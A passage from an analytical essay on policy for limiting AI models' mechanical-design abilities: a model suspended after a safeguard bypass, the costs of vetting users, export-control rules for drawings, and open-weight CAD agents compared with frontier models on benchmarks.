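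Anthropic also objected to the order's implied standard, that one narrow bypass justifies withdrawing a model. It had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI institute and others, and nobody had found a complete way round them. It suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant, so the standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This is a good argument against suspending a model for any bypass at all, but a weaker one when the bypass gives attackers something new.

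Fable 5 did return, with the stricter cyber classifier that Anthropic announced at the end of June.

The dispute concerned software flaws, but engineers who used Fable 5 for tasks such as drawing a bracket lost access to the model along with everyone else. Of the four controls, this one had the broadest effect and the least public evidence behind it. It was also the fastest, since Anthropic disabled the models on the day the letter arrived.

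### Could a developer vet millions of engineers?

Trusted access works tolerably in cybersecurity because few people need to write exploits. Many more people need to design parts. Suppose, for illustration, that a scheme approves 95% of honest applicants and 10% of those who plan harm. It receives applications from 100,000 security professionals and later from 10 million engineers, and 100 people in each group plan harm.

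| | Security | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants refused | About 5,000 | About 500,000 |
| Harmful applicants refused | 90 | 90 |
| Honest refusals per harmful one | About 56 | About 5,600 |
| Staff time at 20 minutes per application | About 19 person-years | About 1,850 person-years |

The scheme is equally accurate in both fields and stops the same number of dangerous people in each. It costs 100 times as much in engineering only because far more people apply.

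Vetting users would probably be less accurate in engineering than in cybersecurity. A security tester can point to a client who owns the target, but someone designing a bracket has no equivalent owner whose consent would show that the work is legitimate. An employer's name or an engineering degree shows that an applicant could do the work honestly, not that they will, and many competent designers have neither.

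Vetting companies instead of individuals would reduce the number of applications. A carmaker could apply once for thousands of employees and take responsibility for them. Much business software already works this way, and the approach would cover a large share of professional engineering.

Restricting users would exclude students, hobbyists, freelancers, inventors without a company, and small workshops that can't spare a week for paperwork. Engineers in countries that the developer or its government distrusts would lose access regardless of their intentions. So would some foreign nationals elsewhere, if a government applied the rule it used for Fable 5. Those excluded would still have CAD programs, and many would just work more slowly. But large firms would get the newest tools first, and a small competitor might never catch up.

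The case for vetting is stronger if it covers only weapons engineering. Most engineers would never have to apply, and an AI developer could start from an existing list, because American law requires companies that make military goods to register with the State Department. Registration identifies a company and its business, but it doesn't show that every employee is trustworthy. A filter would still have to recognise when an unregistered user was working on a weapon, so trusted access would only give honest specialists a way past the filter.

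### How export law treats a drawing

Export law has regulated dual-use engineering for decades. The two main sets of US rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military goods, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods, software and technology, including dual-use items.

ITAR and the EAR both apply to information as well as objects. Under ITAR, "technical data" includes drawings, plans and instructions needed to design, make, repair or modify a military article. The EAR have a similar category called "technology". Sending controlled information abroad is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign person in the United States. Neither set of rules covers published information, and ITAR also excludes the general principles of science and engineering that schools and universities teach.

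The formula for the stress in the camera bracket can therefore be exported freely. A drawing of the bracket normally needs no licence for most destinations, because a camera mount for a car is an ordinary civil product. A drawing of a bracket designed specially for a military drone may count as technical data, even if its shape is simple. There are exceptions for ordinary fasteners and for parts equivalent to ones already in production for civil products. If an armed group used the car bracket unchanged on its drone, the drawing might never have been controlled.

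The legal status of a part depends on its shape, what it was designed for, and what already exists. A company's export officer can look up a design's history, but a model or safeguard classifier can't do that from a sketch with no name on it.

Information can cross a legal border at several points when an engineer uses a model:

- The engineer uploads a controlled drawing. If the developer's servers are abroad, or its foreign staff can read the file, the upload may be an export. The rules make an exception for data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, but a model provider has to decrypt a drawing before the model can work on it.
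- The model sends back a new drawing. If it contains controlled information and the user is a foreign national, this may be an export too.
- A foreign national gets access to the model at all. The order against Fable 5 treated that access itself as something to control, whatever the person asked.

The rules are least settled for new drawings. They assume that an exporter already has some information and sends it to somebody. When a model creates a drawing, it is unclear whether the exporter is the developer that runs the model or the company whose employee asked for the drawing. It is also unclear how either could recognize a restricted export in time, since the developer may not know the user's nationality and the user may not know that the drawing is controlled.

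A company can avoid much of this by keeping controlled work away from outside models, or by using a service that only approved people in its own country can reach. These measures protect the company's own secrets, but they don't stop a stranger from asking a public model for a similar part without mentioning a weapon.

A government can control a whole model instead of assessing individual drawings, as the Commerce Department did in June. But export rules generally don't cover published information, so they do much less to restrict a model whose parameters anyone can download.

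### How long a limit lasts

Restricting access to the best models becomes much less useful once an open-weight model can do the same work. Users of an open-weight model don't need an account, can remove its safeguards, and can keep using their copy whatever the developer or a government later decides.

The UK's AISI estimates the gap between the best closed and open-weight models at four to seven months in cybersecurity. In broader tests, CAISI found a similar gap of about eight months for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither estimate covers mechanical design, and there is no good reason to assume the gap is the same there.

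The length of a gap is also a poor guide to how much people gain by waiting. InfoCom reports that Astra scored 100% on one hacking test, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the scores on another test were 42% and 30%. An open-weight model one generation behind would be almost useless on the first test but fairly competitive on the second.

FunCADBench gave every model the same tasks, so it allows a rough comparison of open-weight and closed models in mechanical design. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, produced fewer than half as many working mechanisms as Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, and none of the most complex ones. Expressing the closed model's lead in months would require running older closed models on the same tasks to find the one that Kimi K3 matches.

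### Two open systems that seem to have caught up

Two recent papers, by overlapping teams based mostly at Lomonosov Moscow State University, could give the impression that no gap is left in CAD. *CADMAGEDDON* (Pavlov, Gavrilov and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent built around Qwen3.8-27B, a medium-sized open-weight model that fits on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. *CADFather* (Savrasov, Elistratov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model with different tools. Both papers compare their agents with frontier models on the first version of BenchCAD, where a score of 1 means perfect overlap with the correct part.

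| System | What it received | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Images | 0.730 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Images, plus Python tools | 0.962 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Images, plus Python tools | 0.959 |
| CADFather | Mesh | 0.968 |
| CADMAGEDDON | Mesh | 0.991 |

The frontier scores are far above those in BenchCAD's first study. Part of the rise comes from newer models, and much of the rest comes from tools. Opus 5.5 could use Python to draw, measure and revise its attempt before submitting it.

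The comparison between open and closed systems is unfair because they received different inputs. A mesh describes the surface of a part as small flat triangles and gives the coordinates of every corner. An agent with a mesh of the camera bracket can measure the 6.5-millimetre width of the bolt holes. An agent with pictures has to estimate the width and has no exact copy of the part to check its answer against.

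CADMAGEDDON relies heavily on this advantage. Its geometry programs slice the mesh, fit lines and circles to each slice, and give every level, outline and row of holes a short name. The language model uses these results to issue a command that amounts to "extend this outline to that level". The programs supply the measurements, build the feature and report where material is missing or extra. The model chooses the next step but rarely has to produce a dimension.

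In CADFather, the language model directs a search. It can get possible next steps from a smaller model trained on CAD or from conventional geometry software, or have an optimiser adjust the dimensions of an existing attempt. The system scores every attempt against the mesh and returns the best one. This is legitimate because the mesh is the input to the task, but a model working from images can't score its attempts this way.

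Each team also tested its agent on its own random sample of 1,000 of the 17,900 parts. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their own models' results on 1,000 parts each, not necessarily the same ones. With averages as close as 0.962 and 0.968, the choice of parts might decide which score is higher.

A smaller experiment helps to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools. Pavlov and colleagues gave the same Qwen model the meshes of 23 public parts from BenchCAD 2.0 in an ordinary coding harness. It scored 0.790, against 0.933 with CADMAGEDDON's tools. It returned nothing for two parts, which probably accounts for about half the difference. Even in the ordinary harness, Qwen with the meshes did much better than frontier models working from images, none of which scored above 0.59 on the equivalent task. This fits the idea that the input matters a great deal but can't prove it, because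 the image task used 28 other, private parts and the Qwen agents had several attempts at each of theirs.

Savrasov and colleagues tested how much their conventional tools contributed by removing the geometry software and the optimiser while letting the trained model make just as many proposals. On a set of real mechanical parts, the agent then failed to produce a valid solid for about 12% of them, compared with none before. Much of the agent's skill therefore came from software that limits on language models would not cover.

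CADFather was also cheaper, costing less than five cents a part at commercial prices for the Qwen model, compared with $5.94 for Opus 5.5 and $1.75 for Astra. Someone who wants to convert thousands of old meshes into editable parts has good reason to prefer the open system even if they can use a frontier model.

Both systems, however, only rebuild shapes that somebody else has already designed. CADMAGEDDON needs a clean mesh of a single part, so it can't yet handle noisy scans like those that Chip Ganassi Racing makes of its old components, and it doesn't build assemblies. It left out walls 0.7 millimetres thick in some parts, and in a part with 51 holes it made at most two. A person with a mesh can often send it straight to a 3D printer anyway. The agent adds an editable version, which is valuable to an engineer but doesn't give the person a design they lacked.

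These results show that a good harness can make up for a weaker model on a well-defined task, and that a developer can't prevent this by restricting its own models. They don't show that open-weight models have caught up in mechanical design. A fair test of that would give Astra the mesh and the same geometry programs Qwen had, or give Qwen only the pictures.

Pavlov and colleagues wanted a system that runs locally because companies often don't want to send proprietary part designs to an outside service. Running locally also gives privacy to people who want to misuse the system. No developer sees their drawings, has an account to suspend, or keeps a record of the project that a reviewer could read.

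### What a few months are worth

Even a short delay can be useful in cybersecurity. If defenders get a strong model four months before attackers do, they can search their own software, fix the flaws they find and send out updates. Flaws they have fixed everywhere stay fixed when attackers get one too, so some of the benefit lasts after the restriction stops working.

Mechanical design has fewer repairs of this kind. If a model makes it easier to design a dangerous device, restricting access for four months mostly delays the device by four months. Governments could use the time to tighten controls on a scarce material or tell manufacturers which orders to question, but they would need to know which devices to worry about. A limit on engineering ability therefore does lasting good only if someone uses the delay to identify those devices.
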